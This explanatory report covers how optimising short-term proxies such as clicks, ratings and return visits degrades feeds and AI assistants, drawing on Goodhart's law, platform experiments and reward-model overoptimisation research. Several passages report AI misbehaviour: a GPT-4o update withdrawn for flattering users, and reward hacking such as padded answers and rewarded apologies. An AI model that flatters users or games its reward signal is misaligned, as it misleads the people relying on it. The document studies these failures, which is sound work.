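# Over-optimising short-term metrics in deployed AI systems: how it degrades them and how to guard against it

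## What deployed AI systems are optimised for

Over-optimisation of short-term metrics happens when the operators of an AI system keep pushing up a quickly readable number, such as clicks or ratings, after further gains in it have stopped doing any good. Feeds, search engines and AI assistants all depend on such numbers. In the long run, their operators want usefulness, trust and users who are still there in two years. These goals take too long to observe, and nobody knows how to measure some of them, so operators use quick measures as substitutes. The substitutes often work well. Problems start when operators keep optimising a measure after it stops tracking the goal it stands for.

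Suppose a team that runs a social network's feed has to choose between the current ranking of posts and a new one that gives more weight to comments. For seven days, the team shows the new ranking to a random 1% of users and compares them with another random 1% who still see the old one. People with the new ranking write 5% more comments, and slightly more of them open the app each day. These numbers are invented, but the situation is routine. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, treats this as the standard problem in the field. Teams have to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users in six months from a week of clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

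The target is what the company wants from its feed in the long run. The comment count is a proxy metric, a quantity that the team can measure quickly and uses in place of the target. Engagement is anything a user does with an item, such as commenting, clicking, liking or watching for some number of seconds. Retention is whether people choose to come back to the app, which companies often measure by counting daily active users (DAU). A quality signal is a score for an item that does not depend on who is looking at it, such as a classifier's estimate that a headline is clickbait. The definitions of engagement, retention and quality follow *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of an earlier workshop with people from seven large platforms. The difference between engagement and retention matters in the example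 because a quarrel under a post produces plenty of comments but may leave the people in it less inclined to open the app next month.

The seven-day comparison is an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because keener users can't choose the new feed, a difference too large to be chance must come from the ranking. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and well over 100,000 such experiments a year. A typical one lasts between three days and three months.

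To measure slower effects, a company can withhold a change from some users, called a holdout group, for months or years. Twitter has had a holdout group since 2016, when it began to rank its feed by predicted engagement but left some users with a chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which the holdout users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. This is evidence that the ranked feed keeps people reading, though the ranking used much besides predicted engagement. Such experiments also measure only how the ranking affects people who view posts, not the people who write them.

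### How a recommender scores items

A recommender picks items for a user from a large stock and ranks them. A search engine does much the same in answer to a query. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the usual steps. Software gathers candidate posts from several sources, and a trained model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post. At LinkedIn these actions include liking, commenting, sharing, and "long dwell", which means staying on the post beyond a set time. The system combines the estimates into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, and applies further business rules. LinkedIn trains its existing model on three weeks of feed data and then updates it every day.

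The system estimates how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, calls this method actuarial, because an insurer prices one driver's policy in roughly the same way, from the records of other drivers.

Instagram's version of the score appears in Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*. Leaving aside some terms that the live system multiplies together, the score of a candidate post *c* is

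s(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(c)

where pⱼ(c) is the prediction for action *j*, such as the probability of a like or the expected seconds of viewing, and wⱼ is the weight that the company gives to that action.

Changing the weights in a feed's scoring formula can change which post ranks first, even if the posts and people's opinions of them stay the same. Suppose a feed scores each post by adding its chance of a click, with a weight of 1, to its weighted chance of a comment. A repair guide has a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, while a post that starts a quarrel has 8% and 3%. If comments have a weight of 0.5, the guide scores 0.105 and the quarrel post 0.095, so the guide comes first. If comments have a weight of 10, the guide scores 0.20 and the quarrel post 0.38, so the quarrel post comes first.

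Real weights can differ by more than that. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like in the working feed weights X published on 13 August 2026. The sum is also usually longer than in the example. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a full ranking algorithm often has several hundred additional terms and context-dependent adjustments, including quality signals.

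### How an assistant learns from a reward signal

An assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, built on a large language model. The model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. In a later stage of training, the model answers many prompts, and each answer gets a score, called the reward signal. The score may come from people who compare two answers and choose the better one, from a second model trained to predict such choices, from an automatic check (such as whether a program runs), or from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

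This procedure accounts for whether an answer helped anyone only through the score. If raters tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, training will produce more confident answers. A gap between what raters reward and what users need is enough to cause this, even if the model has no wish to please.

Operators can remove a reward more easily from a recommender than from an assistant. A new term in Instagram's score is a configuration change, which according to Chen and colleagues can be deployed in hours and reverted just as fast. Training an assistant on a reward changes parameters throughout the model, so the straightforward way to undo it is to restore an earlier version.

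### Four levels at which a company can maximise a metric

The claim that a platform "maximises clicks" can mean at least four things, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish by who uses the metric and for what purpose.

| Level | Use | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | DAU, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback objective | Team goals, usually over 6–12 months, against a holdout group without the new features | Change in views, DAU or quality |
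| Launch objective | Deciding whether to release a feature, usually after a test of 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function objective | Ranking items for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A proxy can enter at any of these levels. DAU, at the top, is already a proxy, because it counts a person who opened the app for something useful the same as one who opened it out of habit and regretted it. A holdout group lets a team measure effects that take months to appear, but a team whose goal is extra views per user can still meet it with posts that people scroll past. Launch decisions widen the gap by using seven days of comments as a proxy for six months of DAU. A large platform makes thousands of these decisions a year, so a criterion that slightly favours the wrong changes can let many of them through.

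The ranking formula uses a predicted action, and the action is itself only a proxy. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that someone will like a post and how often that person has liked posts in the past. A good part of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habit of liking posts, whatever the post. Because a habitual liker's likes are still real engagement, Chen and colleagues keep the original prediction in the score and add a second term, with its own weight, for how much more likely the viewer is to like this post than posts in general.

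Because the levels are separate, a company can truthfully say that it aims at long-term retention while its ranking formula contains little besides predicted clicks and comments. Whether that is a fault depends on how the company set the weights. Instagram's engineers tune theirs through live experiments against a few "north-star" metrics, which links the formula to higher-level goals. This link is hard to make exact because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise long-term retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous enough to cover the possible combinations, and ordinary usage data do not separate the effect of an engagement from differences between the people who engage.

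The table describes feeds. For an assistant, the reward signal plays roughly the same role as the value function, and the other three levels are almost the same. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbots may have a similar launch problem, where the change being launched is a small change to the language model or its standing instructions rather than a new ranking.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of what can go wrong with a proxy comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people and firms hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable for both narrow money and broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank took broad money as its main measure and used the finding as one argument for replacing direct limits on bank lending with control through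 interest rates. The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down.

In his career memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes much of the failure to the new policy itself. Once free of the limits, banks competed for deposits by offering rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Broad money grew for reasons that had little to do with the economic activity it was supposed to track. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen, behaved as before. Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had adopted as its indicator.

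In what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is a number that people have to hit, so it corresponds to the proxy metric in this report, not the long-run goal.

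In the feed example, comments may well have correlated with satisfaction in data collected before anyone ranked posts by comments. Ranking by comments changes which posts people see and, eventually, which posts they write, so the earlier correlation is weak evidence that comments still indicate satisfaction.

Both wordings are too strong if read literally. Broad money in Britain still rose and fell ahead of inflation in the 1970s, even though the estimated relationship had failed, so the measure kept some of its value. Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, which should not happen if a proxy lost its value as soon as someone optimised it. The amount of optimisation a proxy can take before it stops being useful depends on how the proxy and the target are related.

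### Four kinds of instability

A deployed system is stable if its quality and behaviour hold up over time, across updates, and as users and producers adapt to it. Over-optimisation can cause four kinds of instability, though each can also have other causes.

An early gain may fade or reverse. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment in which badges initially raised daily active users by 7%, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. A sign reversal occurs when a change helps in the short run but harms in the long run, or the other way round. Most of the workshop's participants considered sign reversals uncommon, with exceptions such as changes to content quality.

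Behaviour can also change suddenly after an update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

LinkedIn's daily retraining creates a feedback loop, in which a system changes the data it learns from. The model learns from posts that the feed has shown, so a post ranked so low that few people saw it leaves little evidence that anyone would have wanted it.

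Finally, a correction can itself be disruptive. Instagram's extra term for viewers' liking habits is meant to repair one signal, but the engineers tune all the weights jointly, so adding a term disturbs the settings of every other term in the score, as Chen and colleagues point out.

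## Choosing the metric: clicks, time, ratings and return visits

A team that needs a quick proxy for lasting usefulness can choose from six main kinds of measure. Large platforms usually combine several, because any one of them can go up while users are no better off.

| Metric | What it counts | What it misses | How it can rise without helping users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Decisions to open an item | Whether the item was worth opening | Headlines that exaggerate or hold back the point |
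| Time spent | Seconds of reading, watching or chatting | The value of a quick answer; regret afterwards | Autoplay, padding, longer replies |
| Likes and thumbs-up | Approval from people who press the button | Everyone else; errors the user can't spot | Flattery, appeals for likes |
| Survey answers | A sampled user's opinion of one item | Most users and items; whatever the question leaves out | Questions that are easy to answer "yes" to |
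| Quality signals | A property of the item, the same for every viewer | Whether this viewer wants it | Producers copying the features that score well |
| Retention | Decisions to come back | The reason for coming back | Notifications, habit, dependence |

Operators of assistants also track response speed, which they can improve at the expense of the answers.

Metrics also differ in whose opinions they capture. A small fraction of users often produces most of the likes and comments, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and people on Facebook use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A count of likes therefore mostly reflects the views of the people who give them. Surveying randomly chosen users about randomly chosen items reduces this bias but yields far less data.

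### What engagement gets right

Like Twitter with its holdout group, several platforms have tested engagement ranking by giving some users a roughly chronological feed. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, similar experiments cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues collected these figures, along with the 38% drop in posts seen on Twitter. Platforms at their workshop also reported that users with these feeds returned less often, and that this effect lasted months or years.

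Some of that loss probably occurred because predicted clicks and comments are informative about what people want. How much is unclear, because the normal feeds also used other ranking terms and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters.

Some kinds of engagement are also better proxies than others. Workshop participants found that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, tend to matter more for retention than a like. YouTube acted on a similar idea in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time. People click before they see the video, so a misleading title gets as many clicks as an honest one, but viewers tend to abandon a video that disappoints them. YouTube reported that clicks dropped in the short term and retention rose in the long term.

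### What quality signals and surveys add

Content that gets high engagement is often low quality. In 2019 Facebook found that items with higher predicted engagement were more likely to rate as low quality on its internal scale. Facebook later published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. Between 60% and 80% of the listed posts from 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks, for example because an anonymous account had posted unoriginal material.

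In the 2020 experiments, chronological order raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the normal ranking included quality signals. Most platforms give such signals substantial weight. Participants in the workshop generally believed that many of these signals raise long-term retention, even when they reduce engagement at first. At both Facebook and YouTube, the effect of a quality change on activity reversed over time.

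Item-level surveys measure what a particular user thinks of a particular item. A platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?", trains a model to predict the answers, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12%.

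These predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions and options are worded. People respond differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others, and on five-point scales they rarely choose anything below 4. YouTube addressed this skew towards high ratings by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

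A team can also choose a survey question's wording to get the result it wants. Former Facebook employees say the company picked "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. This is a reasonable way to find a useful question, but the answers then provide little independent evidence that the existing measures were right.

Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. The retention benefit of quality signals is therefore better documented than that of surveys.

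### How more use can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay, and shows that good intentions are not enough. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

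The model represents each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" is reflective, and the model treats System 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if it expects the visit to be worth more than it costs.
2. Each item is worth v̄ to system 2 on average, and costs W, the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. It therefore benefits from 1/(1 − q) items on average.
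3. Once system 2 has had enough, the user leaves only if the last item did not appeal to system 1. It does appeal with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness", and then the user goes on to another item. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives system 2 nothing.

Adding the two phases gives the expected session length T, which the platform can see, and the expected value S, which it can't:

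T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The table below uses invented numbers, with W = 1 and v̄ = 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit (T) | Value to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
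| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows the platform sees the same 40% rise in session length, but the user gains in one case and loses most of the benefit in the other. In the last row a visit would last 19 items and be worth −4, so the user gives up the app. If the platform raises p gradually, sessions get longer until they reach 15 items, and any further increase makes the user quit abruptly. A team that maximises session length this way will therefore stop at 15 items, where a visit is worth nothing to the user.

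Moreish content isn't always bad in the model, since people often enjoy the things that grab them. Suppose each item's value rises with its pull, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p. Value to the user then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11. After that, value falls as sessions get longer, reaching zero at almost 19 items, so engagement is a good proxy for value only up to 11 items.

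The main result depends only on the assumption that some of what people do on a platform goes against what they want, and that the platform can't tell which part. It doesn't depend on the stronger assumption that the reflective self is the real one. That assumption is open to objection, because people may say they want documentaries since it sounds better, and enjoy the comedy clips they actually watch.

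### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines how far the posts that an engagement ranking selects differ from the ones people say they want. The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

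Participants preferred the ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers vary. A difference below about 0.2 SD usually counts as small. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so here people used the site more but said they valued the tweets almost no more.

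Ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD), and the difference was larger among political tweets (0.75 SD). They were also more hostile to the political side their author opposed, whether or not it was the reader's own, and they left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents (−0.17 SD). Readers felt angrier and sadder, but also slightly happier (0.12 SD).

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A survey answer is a proxy too, and ranking by it may give people a more comfortable feed that is also more one-sided. The test can't show what a platform could do with all its tweets, because it drew on only about 20 per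 person, half of them picked for engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The audit also captured a single moment, so it can't show whether people would have changed their minds after months with either feed.

### Does retention solve the problem?

Retention looks like the natural alternative to clicks. People decide whether to come back after finding out what the last visit was like, so tricks that win a click should not work for long. OpenAI makes this argument for ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also tracks how often they return, and takes regular visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It added that less time in the product is often a sign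 that it worked, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues supports part of this. In it, System 2 decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps returning must be getting some value from it. But the users in the second and third rows of the table both return, even though one gets seven times as much value from each visit. A team can tell from retention that the value is above zero, but not how far above. The model assumes that people decide to return after calm reflection, and someone who opens an app out of habit or loneliness may not.

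ChatGPT is a counterexample, because return visits reportedly rose with a change that OpenAI itself judged harmful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that return rates had become an important metric at OpenAI by April 2025. According to four employees, users in A/B tests were more likely to come back daily to the version of GPT-4o that the company soon withdrew for flattery.

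The investigation also describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which combined a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users with a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Either way, a company that measured success by daily users would count some of the worst-off people as successes.

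In October 2025, after a safer model proved less popular, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, argued in a New York Times essay republished by DT Next that optimising for daily users probably encourages flattery and can make people more dependent. She was inferring how the company raised the number and gave no direct evidence.

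OpenAI's statements in 2026 kept the distinction between time and return visits, at least at first. In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would not optimise for time spent and would put trust and user experience before revenue. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) doubted that the company could keep the promise about time spent once it sold advertising, and noted that outsiders would struggle to measure whether it had. In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented more frequent use, for a wider range of tasks, as deeper adoption. The range of tasks is more informative than the frequency, because a person who depends on a chatbot for company would also use it more often.

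OpenAI then changed its main metric to "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future income converted to its value today. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out the change in a December memo. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the memo also called weekly active users a proxy metric that is still a step away from revenue. In August 2025, the company had treated return visits as a sign of usefulness.

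Discounted revenue can in principle reward lasting usefulness, since a subscriber who stays for three years is worth more than one who cancels after three months. Brockman also wrote that most projects should use shorter horizons, such as six months, which would exclude much of that difference. He made exceptions for long-term investments such as drug development, and told staff to resist pressures that interfere with the company's mission.

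### How Pinterest optimises for return visits

Retention is hard to rank by, even for a team that is happy with it as a goal. Return visits are rare compared with clicks, they come days later, and nobody can be sure which item caused them. Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to their own boards, has dealt with this by finding earlier, more frequent actions that predict return visits.

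Its 2025 system, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025), uses a ranking model trained to predict whether a user will save a Pin and then return to it. A return means either seeing the Pin again on their own board the same day or tapping on it within a week. Same-day views amount to about 26% of saves, and taps within a week to about 9%. The system adds this prediction to the ranking score, with 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save. In a two-month A/B test with about 12 million users in each group, the number of active users rose by 0.1%, saves by 0.94% and total time spent by 0.39%.

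The new term also increased saves most for topics that people like to look at again, such as beauty and architecture, while saves tended to fall for finance, health and quotes. Someone may save a page of health advice, follow it and never need to see it again, and a proxy based on return visits does not count that benefit.

The 2026 system, described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues), starts with a broader search for predictors. The researchers took people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two. About 4% of these users became that active. Clicks looked like a good sign, but once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins a person had seen, more clicks were associated with less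 future use. Saves and deep exploration of related Pins remained good signs.

From this the team built three additions to the ranking:

- **A reward for what follows:** a Pin earns credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit the later they come.
- **A penalty for false starts:** a Pin loses credit if people open it, leave almost at once and do nothing further with it.
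- **A reward for new interests:** a Pin earns credit if the user engages with it and it is unlike anything in their history.

The first version of the penalty applied to any visit to a Pin that lasted less than one second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but measuring for longer showed that engagement and retention were declining among less regular users, who were more likely to act on a Pin after only a brief look. The team cut the threshold for these users to half a second. In a month-long test, the revised penalty raised "successful sessions" by 0.16% and total time spent by 0.35%, and daily and weekly user numbers trended upward for both regular and less regular users. In a separate test, rewarding what users did after a visit raised weekly active users by 0.1%.

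These randomised experiments are solid evidence that Pinterest can get people to return slightly more often. They are weaker evidence about usefulness, because a "successful session" is one in which the user saves, searches, clicks or does something similar. Pinterest would need to survey users to find out whether they are glad they returned.

### A scoring rule with three parts

The weighted sum that feeds use for predicted actions can also take in a survey prediction and a quality score:

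s = wₑE + wₛA + w_qQ

where E is the predicted chance that the user will engage with the item, A is the predicted chance that they would call it worth their time in a survey, and Q is its quality score from 0 to 1. Take three posts with invented values.

| Post | E | A | Q | Engagement only (1, 0, 0) | With survey (1, 0.5, 0) | With survey and quality (1, 0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.70 | 1.10 |
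| Friend's holiday photos | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | **0.80** | 1.30 |
| Repair guide | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | **1.50** |

Each set of weights puts a different post first. With the survey weight at 0.5, the guide ranks above the quarrel once the quality weight passes 0.2, and above the photos once it passes 0.5. Quality is the same for every viewer, so raising its weight also moves the guide up for people who have nothing to repair.

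Real survey predictions would separate the posts less clearly. At a correlation of 0.2, a well-calibrated model predicts close to the average for most items, so A might run from 0.45 to 0.55 across these posts instead of from 0.20 to 0.70. With a weight of 0.5, it would then add at most 0.05 to the gap between any two posts, and the quarrel would still rank above the photos. The company could raise the weight to compensate, but that would also magnify the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues set Pinterest's weights with an automated search for values that improve retention-related metrics while keeping immediate engagement about the same.

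## How far a proxy can be pushed before it misleads

After choosing a proxy and setting its weights, a team still has to decide how hard to optimise for it. As a feed searches more posts for the highest score, or a company trains a model longer on a reward signal, the results move further from the ordinary cases in which someone first checked that the proxy worked. How much optimisation is too much depends on how the proxy fails.

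### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), several of which can operate at once.

Regressional failure occurs when a proxy equals the target plus a random error, because the item with the highest score probably owes that score partly to the error. A feed that picks the top video out of 1,000 will tend to pick one whose appeal the model has overestimated. The video will tend to fall short of its score, but it is still the best choice given the scores. For this reason, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that the term may only name the error that any imperfect proxy has. In practice, regressional failure matters most for forecasts, because the actual gain tends to be smaller than the predicted one.

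Extremal failure occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the relationship between proxy and target. Among ordinary chatbot answers, longer ones may well be better because they contain more detail. But training on a score that favours length produces answers longer than almost any in the original data, and the extra length is padding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report seeing this in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour can change sharply.

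Causal failure occurs when the proxy and the target are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the target. People who find an app useful open it often. If the company sends more notifications, they will open it more often, but the app will be no more useful. An A/B test of visits won't reveal the problem, because visits did rise. Assistants can fail in the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a scoring model that accidentally learned to favour answers containing apologies. A good answer may include an apology, but adding one to an answer doesn't make it good.

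In adversarial failure, someone with other goals exploits the proxy. For example, an account owner who learns that a feed rewards comments may start ending every post with a provocation. British banks exploited another proxy, broad money, in much the same way when they competed for deposits in the 1970s.

### A worked example with bait

Suppose that every post has some value to the reader, V, and some amount of bait, B, such as an exaggerated headline. Across all posts, V and B are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Engagement is E = V + B, and long-term worth is W = V − 0.5B². A little bait therefore does almost no harm and a lot does serious harm. (The square also penalises posts with far less bait than average, which is a simplification.)

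The team sees only engagement. The expected worth of a post with engagement *e* follows in three steps:

1. V and B contribute equally to E, so each has an expected value of e/2.
2. Once E is known, each still has a variance of 1/2. The expected value of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, so the expected value of B² is e²/4 + 1/2.
3. Expected worth is therefore e/2 − 0.5(e²/4 + 1/2).

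This equals −0.25 at e = 0, rises to +0.25 at e = 2, and falls back to −0.25 at e = 4. At e = 6 it is −1.75, which is lower than the expected worth of a post picked at random (−0.5).

A feed shows the post with the highest engagement among its candidates, so a larger stock of posts means more pressure on the proxy.

| Candidate posts | Average engagement of the top post | Its expected worth |
|---|---|---|
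| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | −0.6 |

Ranking by engagement helps a good deal with 10 candidate posts, but with 1,000 it does slightly worse than picking at random. The team could easily miss this because the correlation between engagement and worth across all posts is 0.58, which looks healthy. The feed shows the posts with extreme engagement, and there are too few of them to affect the correlation much.

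The example combines regressional and extremal failure. Half of any high score is bait, which is regressional failure. This alone would only slow the gains, because if bait were harmless, expected worth would be e/2 and would keep rising. The decline is extremal failure, caused by the squared term, which is negligible for ordinary posts but dominates for extreme ones.

The turning point depends on how harmful bait is. If the 0.5 in the formula for W were 0.1, expected worth would peak at e = 10, about seven standard deviations above the mean, which no real feed would reach. So an imperfect proxy doesn't have to cause over-optimisation, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points out. For example, a score that is too high by the same amount for every item still ranks the items correctly.

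### Features that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about proxies that omit something people care about. They illustrate it with a recommender whose designer wants to maximise the sum of advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, content diversity and community health. Because attention and screen space are scarce, they cap the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100.

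The best possible feed has 5 each of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community health, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no amount can go below zero, the optimiser ends up with about 7.1 of each of those and no diversity or community health, for a total of 14.1. When the feed starts out in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and a healthy community, the total rises at first, levels off and then drops.

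According to the theorem, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the target below any level one cares to name, whichever features the proxy includes. It rests on these assumptions:

- More of any feature is better, and the proxy rises with every feature it counts.
- The features compete for limited resources, so at the limit more of one means less of another.
- Going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad on balance. Diminishing returns are one reason this might hold.
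- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to do that much harm.
- The optimiser keeps pursuing the same proxy all the way to its maximum.

Real feeds may not meet these conditions. The theorem describes only an end point, so the proxy could still work well for a long time before then. Features can also support each other. Honest headlines may increase both trust and return visits, whereas in the model, once resources run out, improving one feature always means reducing another. There may be a limit to how far the omitted features fall, because people who are miserable on a platform leave, which reduces the revenue that the proxy does count. Finally, companies often change their proxies.

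Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to keep updating the proxy so that it counts whichever features matter most at the moment. Small steps then improve the target, provided that the optimiser doesn't waste resources and the system changes more slowly than people can respond. The other is to hold the omitted features constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in the target. They show that combining the two leads to the best possible outcome. Both are demanding, because someone has to know what the proxy omits and how much it matters.

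### The reward-model experiments of 2022

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They studied reward models, which predict people's choices between answers. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called it the gold model.

The researchers used the gold model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

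They optimised using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the proxy's scores.

The researchers measured how far the answers had moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Dividing an answer's probability under the optimised system by its probability under the original model gives a ratio. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the optimised system's answers. If the optimised system is typically ten times as likely as the original to give its answers, the divergence is about 2.3. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

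With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and R as the gain in the gold score, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure, and the gap between the proxy's early gains and the gold model's to regressional failure.

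Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance.

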